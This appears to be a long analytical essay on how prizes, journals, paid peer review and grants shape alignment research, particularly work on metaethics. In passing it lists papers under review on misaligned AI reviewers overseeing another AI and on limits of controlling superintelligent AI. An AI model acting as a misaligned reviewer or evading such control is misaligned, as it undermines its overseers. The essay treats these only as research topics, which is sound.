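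The same reader proposed a $1 billion prize that wouldn't require anyone to define a solution. Ten juries, one a year for the next ten years, would judge each year's work, and each jury would give $10 million to whoever had most helped things go well in the year being judged. An argument that looked brilliant at first but proved wrong in year five would stop earning money, and an overlooked one could start to. This suits slow and disputed subjects better than any single verdict could. But the juries would have to agree on what had helped, and researchers without other income would still need grants to do the work.

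## Journals, institutes and paid reviewing in alignment research

A job can support years of work on one problem, whereas a contest ends within months. Employers also influence which problems researchers respect, because people notice which research leads to good jobs. In alignment, many of those jobs are at the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

### Companies as employers

One critic within the field estimates that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at frontier AI companies. The critic argues that those companies' incentives largely explain common opinions about how hard alignment is and how well preparations are going. If so, a researcher on a problem that no company cares about may struggle to win respect even from people who have never worked at one.

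The figure is hard to check. In the 2025 census discussed earlier, Anthropic's 40 people were about 6% of the 620 technical staff. But Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", mostly in company training teams. If all 500 work at companies and the census missed them all, companies employ at least 540 of 1,120 people, or 48%. The share therefore depends on whether training a commercial model to behave well counts as safety research. Weighting by talent requires another judgement, which is circular if people judge talent by papers on large models.

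Even an accurate share would not show that companies change what people consider important, because someone who already thinks that experiments on large models matter most is more likely to take a job running them. Companies do have a strong pull, though. Resolution, a new nonprofit, says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it pays well above academic and charitable norms but will not match the equity that frontier companies give their staff.

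The companies also have a good case, since their researchers can study unreleased models, run experiments that few universities could afford, and put successful methods into products. They have hired philosophers too. Amanda Askell went to Anthropic and Iason Gabriel to Google DeepMind, and Joe Carlsmith, whose essays did well in LessWrong's latest review, joined Anthropic in late 2025. For a philosopher interested in machine values, this may be the best-paid work available. But a company's philosophers may have little time to study what moral claims mean, because the company has to decide how its next model should behave whether or not that question is settled.

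The critic saw two possible remedies. Established disciplines could study AI on their own terms, perhaps with worse tools but less exposure to company incentives. Or the field could create institutions, such as journals, through which people deliberately decide what deserves respect.

### A journal that names metaethics

*The Alignment Journal* opened to all authors on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). It covers the scientific foundations of understanding and steering AI systems, and its list of especially welcome subjects includes "Moral philosophy, including metaethics". A philosopher who works on values in AI could therefore publish peer-reviewed work there that alignment researchers might read.

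The editors want claims that would still matter if someone deleted every model and dataset the paper mentions. They reject most benchmark papers without review, along with papers that report what someone found inside a model but make no general claim. In Wentworth's story, Bob's small results might well fail this test. Alice, who found no way to make progress on her problem, could do better, because the journal invites impossibility results and attempts at a formal theory "that failed for an articulable reason". She would need to explain the obstacle, but she would then have something to show her funders.

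The journal also accepts papers that translate or combine existing ideas, even if they make no new discovery. This could give people a reason to close the gap that Dale and Saad found between philosophy and alignment research.

Metaethicists would still face some obstacles. A paper has to improve people's understanding of AI, so an argument for moral realism would qualify only if its author showed what followed for AI systems. The editors are also unlikely for now to review work on the ethics and governance of AI, which authors may find hard to distinguish from moral philosophy. Finally, the journal requires sound arguments, which in philosophy means valid reasoning from true premises, and metaethicists usually dispute the premises. Reviewers will probably have to settle for checking that the conclusion follows and that the author has answered the main objections.

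In the discussion of *An alignment journal coming soon*, by MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), someone asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy, while admitting that reviewers would struggle with it. The journal's organisers called this a big question and asked for examples of papers that the journal ought to publish. Such a list would help a philosopher judge whether a year's work had any chance of acceptance.

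### Whose respect the journal can offer

MacKinlay and Riedel want people to gain status by editing, reviewing for and publishing in the new journal. The journal has no status of its own yet, so it has to rely on its editors' reputations. Vanessa Kosoy, who won the AI Alignment Prize eight years earlier, is one of eight senior editors. The others include professors at MIT and Stanford and the philosopher Seth Lazar. Advisers include Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. The machine-learning researchers who objected to the judges of AI Alignment Awards would recognize more names among the journal's editors and advisers.

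The boards also have links to AI companies. Tsimerman works on safety at OpenAI, and the senior editor Benjamin Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind. These researchers bring expertise, and excluding everyone with a company job would rule out much of the field. But if the critic is right about incentives, they may also bring some company opinions. When a reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered the journal money, an organiser thought the risk of bias outweighed the benefit, but would consider personal donations from company employees.

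The journal forbids authors to publish the same work in another journal, so a philosopher who publishes there gives up the chance to place that work in an established philosophy journal. That is a reasonable choice for someone seeking a job in alignment, but a poor one for someone who needs a philosophy department to grant tenure. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled charitable fund, provides the first year's money, with supplementary support from elsewhere. Longer funding would make publishing there less risky, because an article counts for less on a CV if the journal has closed.

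When submissions opened, the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review and none published. One is about when a panel of misaligned AI reviewers can still keep another AI safe. Another describes the limitations of existing methods for controlling superintelligent AI, useful work that would earn little credit under the priority rule. None is about metaethics. The closest is *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, a mathematical study of when an AI that pursues a slightly wrong version of human values causes a catastrophe.

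### Paying people to check other people's work

Reviewers have little incentive to be careful, because almost all the benefit of a careful review goes to the rest of the field. Early-career researchers do much of the work, and reviewers are rarely paid, as Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*. The AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a programme committee of 28,000 people. A paper on an unfashionable subject must compete for the attention of the same overworked reviewers.

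The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early. In one tentative schedule, it proposed $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the reviewer finished before a four-week deadline. The table shows what reviewers would earn under this schedule.

| Length of paper | Ordinary review in four weeks | Ordinary review in one week | Excellent review in four weeks |
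|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | $200 | $500 | $400 |
| 10 pages | $300 | $600 | $600 |
| 20 pages | $500 | $800 | $1,000 |

For papers under ten pages, a reviewer who has to choose between speed and excellence earns more by being quick. Holmström and Milgrom described this problem, which arises here because an editor can measure a review's date exactly but its quality only roughly. It could be worse for philosophy, where a short argument may take weeks to check. *The Journal of Finance* avoids the problem because, under its *JF Referee Honorarium & Credit Policy Updates*, reviewers can receive $250 only if the editor certifies that a report is both timely and high-quality.

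The journal's organisers expected to adjust the payments to reviewers or scrap them if they had bad effects. They worried that reviewers would argue over what counted as excellent, that editors would favour their friends, and that academics would see the scheme as a way to pocket charitable money. Some government employees and foreign students cannot accept payment, so the journal planned to let reviewers direct the money to a charity.

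A trial at a medical journal found that cash could encourage people to review, and estimated that paying $250 for every review would cost that journal nearly $150,000 a year. The alignment organisers also offered up to $500 a review for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. The first reports came back promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply to authors afterwards. A conference deadline may explain the prompt reports, so the pilot is weak evidence about the effect of payment. The slower replies do suggest that a speed bonus should cover the whole exchange, not just the first report.

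Paying reviewers does not guarantee that enough will volunteer. The four papers listed in October needed nine reviewers in total and had three. The list was new, so this may only mean that the editors had just started looking. Anyone can nominate themselves to review a listed paper. This should help the journal find the few people who care about an obscure subject, but it may also attract an author's allies.

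AI could change which reviews the journal needs to pay for. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) report that AI reviews were better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid experts whose work editors and authors had judged unusually good. The Alignment Journal already lets reviewers use AI. Its organisers also considered buying specialised AI reports at $30 to $50 a paper, compared with the roughly $3,000 they thought reasonable to spend on human reviewers.

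If AI can find errors more cheaply than people can, the case for paying human reviewers depends on whether their reviews bring researchers more credit. A respected philosopher's signed approval may raise a researcher's standing more than an equally careful AI report would. But the philosopher might read the paper less closely than the AI did, and colleagues would then be giving more weight to the less reliable review.

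### Publishing what the reviewers thought

The Alignment Journal will attach a review summary to every paper it publishes, whereas most journals publish only the decision to accept a paper. One reviewer draws on the other reviews to write a few paragraphs about the paper's contribution, its weaknesses and who should read it. Reviewers can sign the summary, which gives them some public credit for the work.

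In the ODYSSEY pilot, for example, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann reviewed a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice that Dai first proposed. Herrmann warned that the theorems rested on strong assumptions and might disappoint readers who wanted surprising mathematics. The paper's value lay in making precise what counts as a fair test of a decision theory. Herrmann explained that such tests are hard to design because many ways of judging the theories assume the points in dispute.

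Metaethics has the same difficulty. A summary like Herrmann's could describe what a philosopher had achieved without endorsing the philosopher's conclusions, and could make credit depend less on whether the funder had heard of the author. But the summaries may be too favorable. Authors can withdraw their paper if they dislike its summary, so editors have a reason to choose wording that everyone will accept. There was very little conflict over the summaries in the pilot, which could mean that reviewers were fair or that they were lenient.

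The organisers also plan to give awards, some long after publication. Choosing a paper of the year in retrospect would give critics time to find mistakes, although a year may be too short in philosophy. The organisers acknowledge that if the journal accepts many papers and honours a few, most of the prestige will depend on editors' decisions that authors have little chance to appeal.

### Grants for chosen subjects

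Publishing in a journal can earn researchers credit for work on metaethics, but it cannot provide them with an income. Several funders now offer alignment researchers salaries far larger than the earlier prizes, but they mostly describe mathematical or experimental subjects.

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million from governments, charities and companies. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced a first group of 60 grantees, so about one applicant in thirteen has received money. The response shows that many people outside the established alignment groups will at least write a proposal when a large funder asks for one. Some of them may have relabelled work they were already doing, which takes far less effort than changing topic.

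OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* says that the company has no influence over the selection, and that projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. The subjects it lists include computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, but not metaethics. A philosopher could perhaps fit a proposal under another heading, but the institute also judged applications on feasibility and "actionability". Those are sensible tests for public money, but a three-year proposal to study whether moral claims can be true would have trouble passing either.

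Resolution, founded in June 2026, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), the funder's chief executive calls it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The Alignment Research Center's prizes for eliciting latent knowledge, among the most generous in the field, totaled less than one five-hundredth of the grant. Resolution is sure of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs.

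Resolution plans to bring together a critical mass of researchers in several areas and give them AI systems that do part of the theoretical work. This resembles Kitcher's remedy of moving a whole group at once. Salaries also spare researchers the risk of competing for a prize and earning nothing.

Resolution chose theory partly because it can be checked. It argues that AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical questions, and that theory offers more sources of "ground truth" than experiments aimed at a better score. This is true of mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof, but the argument gives no reason to include metaethics. As AI takes over more of the research, funders may favour checkable problems even more, because they can turn money directly into verified results. Philosophy's share of funding could then shrink even as total funding grows substantially.

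Resolution plans to spend a small part of its grant on outside research, which might cover subjects it does not study itself. It also hopes more charitable money will come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made wealthy by Anthropic shares. Their donations could make researchers less dependent on jobs at AI companies, but many of these donors will have formed their views on which problems matter while working at those companies.

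### Paying mathematicians to understand AI's proofs

Mathematicians have recently received money for reviewing, which usually brings little credit. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. In one, the model had used +1 where the paper's own conventions required −1. With the right sign, a quantity that was supposed to be zero was not, so the theorem the proof relied on no longer applied. The other two depended on the same construction. 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts and that only about 42% of the main results came with material that a computer could check.

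On 15 October, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with the rise of AI in their field. Each company promised $5 million, and part of Anthropic's contribution will be computing power and access to its models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the foundation will choose among proposals and support workshops, conferences and other activities, including developing standards for reviewing AI-assisted results.

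If $15 million were divided equally among the 719 remaining manuscripts, each would receive about $21,000, seven times what the Alignment Journal's organisers thought reasonable for reviewing a paper. But nobody has promised to spend it that way. The money can pay for people to read and explain proofs, but it won't necessarily earn them professional recognition. Someone who spends a year explaining a proof after a workshop has met to read it may still have nothing that a hiring committee counts as a discovery.

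AI companies' reputation in mathematics depends on mathematicians accepting their results, which gives them a motive to fund reviews that they lack in metaethics. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) connects OpenAI's pledge with mathematicians' anger. Having an independent foundation choose the recipients is a sensible way to stop the companies from paying for friendly reviews. A similar fund could pay philosophers to examine the assumptions about value in AI companies' published plans, but someone would first have to make the companies want the scrutiny.

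### What to measure

All these schemes are too new for anyone to know whether they move people to neglected problems. The Alignment Journal's organisers have promised to publish figures on speed, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction, which will show how well the journal is run. To find out whether it attracts people to new subjects, they could compare each paper with its authors' earlier work, as Hill and colleagues did when they measured the pivot penalty.

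Researchers could also test how much credit the Alignment Journal confers by showing hiring committees and grant reviewers invented CVs that differ in a single line. Some would list a paper in the Alignment Journal, and others would list the same paper in a philosophy journal or a conference workshop. If alignment groups valued the Alignment Journal listing and philosophy departments ignored it, the journal would mainly be helping people who had already decided to leave philosophy. The editors could test the speed bonus by offering it on a random half of papers and asking people who don't know which papers carried the bonus to rate the reviews.

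The Alignment Project has a natural comparison group in the 41 applicants it shortlisted but did not include among its first 60 grantees. If half of the grantees were still working on the problem they proposed in five years, compared with a quarter of the others, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. With so few people, a difference between 35% and 25% could be due to chance. The institute could get a clearer answer in later rounds by choosing at random among proposals that its reviewers rate about equally. The Howard Hughes study suggests that it would also have to be patient.

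The best evidence on company jobs would come from comparing people who accepted an offer with people who declined one. If the two groups had similar interests beforehand but worked on different problems afterwards, the jobs probably changed what they worked on. Surveying both groups before and after about which problems they consider important would help to distinguish the critic's claim about opinions from the simpler possibility that people do the work their employer pays for without changing their views.

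## Rewarding work on metaethics when no test can confirm the answer

Someone has to judge the work submitted for a grant or contest on metaethics, but the people best qualified to do so disagree about the answers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, and the rest gave some other answer. If a funder drew three judges at random from such a group, about two panels in three would have a realist majority, so most of the judges reading an essay against realism would usually think its conclusion false before they began.

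A prize for metaethics can work only if philosophers can recognise good work on a question while disagreeing about its answer. A funder could balance the panel between opposing views, but the panel would deadlock if judges just voted for their own side.

### Judging an argument without judging its conclusion

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, think that people who disagree about a philosophical question can still agree on how good an argument about it is. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall, and Bob objects that it breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that the objection is sound. They can also agree that if Alice has limited her theory to finite cases, the objection hardly matters.

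Cooper and colleagues built the dataset from 951 critiques of short texts on ethics, AI safety, decision theory and other subjects. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target was to the text and how much it weakened that target. They also gave each critique an overall score.

One of the texts is about an old question in metaethics, whether anyone can derive a claim about what people ought to do from purely factual premises. It contains this argument: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The first premise only reports what someone believes, so one critique's objection that it already contains an "ought" is mistaken, and three raters gave that critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The same raters gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to a better critique,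 which places the moral claim in the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, that implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

Raters can disagree about the details and still reach similar verdicts. Four raters scored a critique of approval voting, a system that lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. Their scores for strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35.

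Cooper and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the ratings, so the examples don't show how often raters agree. The raters also worked together on the project and discussed their larger disagreements. Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and nobody else rated more than 211. A harder test would be to have realists and anti-realists who have never met score the same critiques independently.

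There is less evidence that judging arguments leads to better conclusions. Cooper and colleagues point out that people usually form philosophical views by weighing arguments, but this does not show that their views improve.

### What essay contests have rewarded

In 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, held a contest for essays that might affect its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. It divided $225,000 among six of the 135 entries. Judging essays by their effect on its views suits a funder, because its grants depend on what it believes and it can tell whether an essay has changed its mind. But a wrong essay can persuade a judge, and a correct one won't change the mind of a judge who already agrees with it.

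The judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. They could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing different winners. They also asked researchers not to treat the winning subjects as the best ones to explore further. That was honest, but a funder who wanted to draw people to a neglected problem would want the winning essays to influence what researchers study next.

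Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which people estimated the risk of human extinction and other disasters. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI, although the tournament had ended before the contest began.

A smaller 2024 contest was closer to metaethics. AI Impacts offered $25,000 for essays on how AI might automate wisdom and philosophy. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt defined philosophy as trying to find answers by thinking when nobody can observe them. The judges were to consider whether an entry addressed an important part of the subject, contained good analysis or new ideas, was clearly written, and offered something to build on. An essay with a false conclusion could meet all of these criteria.

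AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports 90 entries. The judges cut the first prize from the advertised $10,000 to $7,000 and paid ten runners-up instead of four. They said this split fitted their assessments better.

They also published their criticisms of the winners. Rudolf Laine took first prize for essays linking wisdom to the use of stored experience rather than working out each answer afresh. Bradford Saad, a philosopher on the panel, was persuaded that this distinction explains much of the difference between wisdom and intelligence. David Manley, another philosopher, thought that what makes a judgement wise is mostly something else, and recommended reading a rival entry as a counterbalance.

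Two judges warned readers to be very critical of Thane Ruthenis's second-place essay. Saad had already seen many of its ideas in the writings of the rationalist community around LessWrong, and suspected that a philosopher unfamiliar with them would greatly overestimate the essay's originality. A panel for work on metaethics in alignment would need judges from both philosophy and the rationalist community, because each group could mistake ideas familiar to the other for new ones.

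The table compares these contests with one held in 2026 on a problem in ethics and decision theory called cluelessness.

| Contest | Entries | Paid for essays | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI worldviews (2023) | 135 | $225,000 | $1,667 |
| Wisdom and philosophy (2024) | 90 | $25,000 | $278 |
| Cluelessness (2026) | 76 | $5,500 | $72 |

The 2023 contest paid 23 times as much per entry as the 2026 one but attracted less than twice as many entries. The contests differed in subject and in how much work an entry took, and the 2026 contest had advertised a much larger prize that nobody won. Still, a few thousand dollars seems enough to get dozens of people to write about an abstract problem.

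### A large prize for a decisive argument

The philosophical researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people's evidence about the long-run effects of their actions is too coarse to compare those actions. If he is right, someone who wants to do the most good for everyone, now and in the future, has no justified view about which action is better. In summer 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum invited critiques of this argument, with money from Macroscopic Ventures. According to PhilEvents' *CFP*, entrants could attack a premise, deny that the conclusion followed, or accept the conclusion and explain how to act anyway. Besides the ordinary prizes, the organisers offered up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution.

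Elliott Thornley won the $2,500 first prize for arguing that even people who accept most of DiGiovanni's reasoning can rule out some options. Suppose someone has two estimates of the future and no reason to prefer either. The table shows the expected value of three projects under each estimate.

| Project | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

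Project A beats C on the first estimate and loses to it on the second, while B does the opposite. Someone who prefers one project to another only if it scores higher on both estimates therefore cannot rank C against A or B. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 5 on both estimates, so it beats C whichever estimate is right.

Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, called this "a really neat argument" but did not find it very persuasive. Project A is best on one estimate but might be terrible on the other, and Clifton did not think such weak support should outweigh other moral considerations.

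Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the judges withheld the $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. The prize remains open. DiGiovanni, one of the three judges, had written the argument that the essays addressed, and so had an obvious reason to find its critics unconvincing. But DiGiovanni also understood the argument best, and found that several entrants had misunderstood it. It would be fairer to let the author reply to each finalist and have other people make the decision.

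DiGiovanni did change position on a smaller question. An essay that shared second place argued for a version of bracketing, the idea of basing decisions only on the consequences one is not clueless about. This version starts from what is good for each individual, and DiGiovanni wrote that the essay had made it more attractive. Judges may be able to recognise a step like this long before anyone settles the main question, which is a reason to reward partial progress rather than offer a single prize for the answer.

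In the discussion of *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, one person could not see how to enter. They wrote that the key premise seemed to be an assertion they did not find convincing, so they did not know how to challenge it. Arguments in metaethics often depend on premises like this.

The organisers hoped to find at least one new researcher worth funding for longer, and were cautiously optimistic afterwards. At least three academic philosophers took part. Another winner, Magnus Vinding, entered under a pseudonym because he had dealt with all the judges before and thought blind review would be fairer. Will Aldred admitted he hadn't thought of this when he designed the contest.

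### Paying in time and journal articles

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran a fellowship that gave a group of academic philosophers several months to work on AI safety. They could turn the work into articles for philosophy journals, which help with jobs and promotion in their discipline. This makes changing subject less risky for their careers, because fellows can return to a philosophy department with publications from their time away. The funder also does not have to judge the conclusions, because the journals' referees decide which articles are good enough to publish.

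The drawback is that referees choose papers that interest philosophers. A fellow might find that AI developers are confused about a point philosophers settled long ago, but a philosophy journal would have little reason to publish the explanation. The new Alignment Journal, which accepts papers that translate existing ideas, might be a better place for it.

Permanent research groups can support researchers for longer. *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the London School of Economics has received $5.3 million from the foundation Good Ventures for a group that will study the challenges of transformative AI and foundational questions about value and rational choice. That is almost a thousand times what the cluelessness contest paid for essays. Andreas Mogensen, who helped judge that contest, is one of the group's two leaders. Both leaders already did this kind of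 philosophy at Oxford, so the gift may do more to keep people in the field than to attract new ones.

A contest can also lead to a grant. Cambridge Digital Minds lets entrants to its Inter-AI Morality Prize attach a research plan of up to 300 words. Winners and other promising entrants may receive between $10,000 and $300,000 to continue their work. The largest grant would be 15 times the first prize, so the chance of a grant may matter more than the prize to someone who wants to change subject.

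### Four rewards for one question

A concrete question shows what a funder could pay for. Suppose an AI has 60% confidence in one moral theory and 40% in another. It could follow the theory it finds more credible, or weigh both by its confidence in them. It is considering an action that the first theory rates one point better than doing nothing and the second rates ten points worse. If it follows the more credible theory, it acts. If it weighs both, the action scores

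0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4,

so it does nothing.

This calculation assumes that a point means the same in both theories. If a point in the second theory is worth less than 0.15 of a point in the first, the score becomes positive and the AI should act after all. Philosophers have no agreed way to make such comparisons. The question also depends on metaethics, because if moral claims express feelings rather than state facts, it is unclear what it would mean to have 60% confidence in a moral theory.

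A funder could offer a prize for a clear statement of the problem. Replying to a philosopher, Dai suggested that philosophers should make the philosophical problems of AI safety easier for others to understand, since trying to solve them directly is very hard. The prize would resemble the Harvard challenge that paid for questions about diabetes. To judge an entry, the funder could ask supporters of both approaches whether it was fair to them. The funder could also test whether engineers who had read the entry could predict what each approach would require an AI to do in cases they had not seen.

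An entrant could do well on the second test by writing a statement that hides the main difficulty. For example, assuming that a point is worth the same in every theory would make the predictions easy. The funder could guard against this by offering a smaller reward to anyone who finds an important assumption that a statement left out.

Suppose a prize is offered for refuting a philosopher's published claim that an AI should always choose the action with the best score, weighted by its confidence in each moral theory. A critic points out that a theory in which the AI has only 0.1% confidence could then determine what it does. If that theory rated an action a million points worse than the alternatives, the weighted loss would be 1,000 points, which might far exceed the weighted differences under the other theories. The philosopher may accept this consequence, so judges would need to decide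 whether it follows and how much of the position depends on it, without deciding whether it is intolerable.

Critics could game this prize by attacking positions that nobody holds, or by finding slips that the author could correct in a sentence. It would help to score critiques on Cooper and colleagues' scales and, as they recommend, multiply centrality by strength. A devastating objection to a side remark might then score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while a fairly strong objection to the main premise might score 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The funder should also choose the target positions itself, because otherwise a philosopher could publish a weak argument for a friend to refute.

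The number of entries could be a greater problem, because AI can produce critiques almost without limit. Cooper and colleagues took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. At ten minutes each, a thousand critiques would take a single judge 167 hours. Contestants could do some of the rating. In FQxI's essay contest *How Quantum is Life?*, authors could become finalists only if they had rated three assigned essays. But contestants have a reason to mark down their rivals, so it would be safer to use their ratings to discard hopeless entries than to choose the winner.

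A funder could ask ten philosophers how confident they are that an AI should weigh several ethical theories, then award a prize for work that brings their answers closer together. This would reward agreement on a wrong answer as much as on a right one, and it would give nothing for a new objection that rightly makes people less sure of a consensus.

The philosophers could also help a friend win by exaggerating their initial disagreement. Suppose one camp is 70% confident in a view and the other is 30% confident, but they report 90% and 10% at the start. If they report honestly at the end, the gap will seem to have halved, from 80 points to 40, although nobody has changed their mind. Collecting their views before announcing the prize would prevent this.

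A funder might do better to pay two opponents for a joint account of what they disagree about. In this example, they might find that both would accept weighting if someone could show how to compare points between theories. Other researchers would then know where to work, even if the two never agreed. Opponents could still invent a neat disagreement to collect the money, so the funder should ask other members of each camp whether the account describes their reasons too.

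**Delayed judgement.** A funder could pay part of any of these prizes immediately and the rest after five years, if the work had survived criticism. Winners would then have a reason to discourage criticism, or to get friends to cite the work to make it seem influential. The funder could pay critics to look for mistakes in the meantime, and appoint new judges for the second decision. Five years may be long enough to find a faulty step in an argument about weighting theories, but it will not settle whether moral realism is true.

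### When AI writes the entries

Judges increasingly have to read work written by AI. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran detection software on a sample of 11,954 philosophy papers published since 2021 and estimated that AI wrote around 12% of the text in 2026. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the software, which Noichl considers much better than it was three years ago. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) describes floods of AI-generated submissions to some journals, and some referees' reports that were also written by AI.

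Organisers have responded in very different ways:

- OSPAIC's *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, a new conference and annual volume with a $10,000 prize for the best paper, bars papers written by AI.
- Cambridge Digital Minds allows AI help if entrants describe it, but only people can be authors.
- The Marc Sanders Foundation will offer a one-time prize in the philosophy of mind that permits AI help and requires entrants to hide it from the judges, according to Weinberg (2026), in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*.

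Hiding AI help from judges stops them from marking an essay down for it. But Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that authorship is useful evidence. An expert who spends months on a view has in effect vouched that it deserves attention, and the same words from an AI would be weaker evidence of that. This is a good reason for busy readers to choose human work, but a weaker one for judges, who have to read the essay anyway and can assess its argument directly.

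The AI Philosophy Competition went furthest by requiring essays that AI had mostly written. Thornley organised it with the philosopher Zachary Goodsell to find out how good AI is at philosophy. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January. These will show which AI essays the judges like best, but to learn how the essays compare with human work, the organisers would have to mix in essays by philosophers without telling the judges which were which.

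Autonomous AI agents could enter, but only with a human custodian to handle correspondence and perhaps the prize money. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an email from an AI agent called Clips, which had written an essay and was having trouble with this rule. The custodian does not count as the author, so if such an essay won, no person would clearly deserve credit for its philosophy.

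### Which work will still earn credit

AI is already making checkable results easier to produce. Weinberg (2026) notes in *Those OpenAI Math Results* that the mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October contained 337 results on open problems, and that the average result took about three hours of computing. If AI can prove a theorem in an afternoon without a mathematician, proving one will probably earn less credit than it used to. Researchers might then turn to questions on which people still have an advantage.

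The earlier example of ten researchers and two problems shows why they might not. Suppose AI solves the easy problem, A, leaving only the harder problem, B. If judges always recognise a correct answer to B, all ten researchers can move there and expect credit of 0.201 each, about as much as before. If judges recognise only one correct answer in five, each expects 0.040, less than half of the 0.097 they expected from A. Many would then prefer a job directing AI systems, because AI would have taken over the checkable work without making the uncheckable work any more attractive.

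It is uncertain how long people will keep an advantage on open-ended questions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve. The papers were on AI, not philosophy, but judges of metaethics would also have to assess open-ended work.

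Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI to drive much of philosophy even without further advances in the technology. Strohmaier knew of no well-documented case of AI solving a philosophical problem, but argues that philosophy suits AI because its questions depend heavily on one another. A claim in metaphysics may rest on others about language, knowledge or physics. AI agents can search all these literatures, turn published theories into formal statements and look for counterexamples. Strohmaier considers decision theory and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, among the most promising areas. The question about weighing moral theories is close to both, unlike the question of whether moral facts exist.

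If Strohmaier is right, philosophy will need a lot of money for computing, and credit may go to whoever can afford it. A philosopher with a small grant could still choose the question and interpret the results, but a prize for the best counterexample would favour the entrant with the most computing power.

Some philosophers are already building such systems. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a prototype called Pensatura, which records each argument's premises, the objections to it and the claim that the premises support the conclusion. Pensatura can use Lean to check that a formally stated conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't check that the premises are true.

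There is some evidence against relying on AI's philosophical judgement. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) had language models repeatedly define a concept, find counterexamples and repair the definition. Philosophers have improved their definitions this way over long periods, but the models failed to do so in a shorter time. The paper did not test people over the same length of time, so the comparison may be unfair to the models.

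Cooper and colleagues also had AI models rate the critiques. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, accepted the mistaken objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument, giving it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. More capable models generally gave ratings closer to those of the human raters, so current models may well avoid this error. Letting models reason for longer before answering usually did not help, although it has helped greatly in mathematics.

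Philosophers may also be unreliable judges of AI. A three-year study followed 16 of them as they assessed anonymous answers to philosophical questions and discussed what AI could do. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that they increasingly recognised AI's formal competence but also drew a sharper line around what they considered genuine philosophical thinking. They may have learned from AI's failures what matters in philosophy, or been protecting their profession's standing. Asking philosophers to write down their criteria before they see any answers would help show which.

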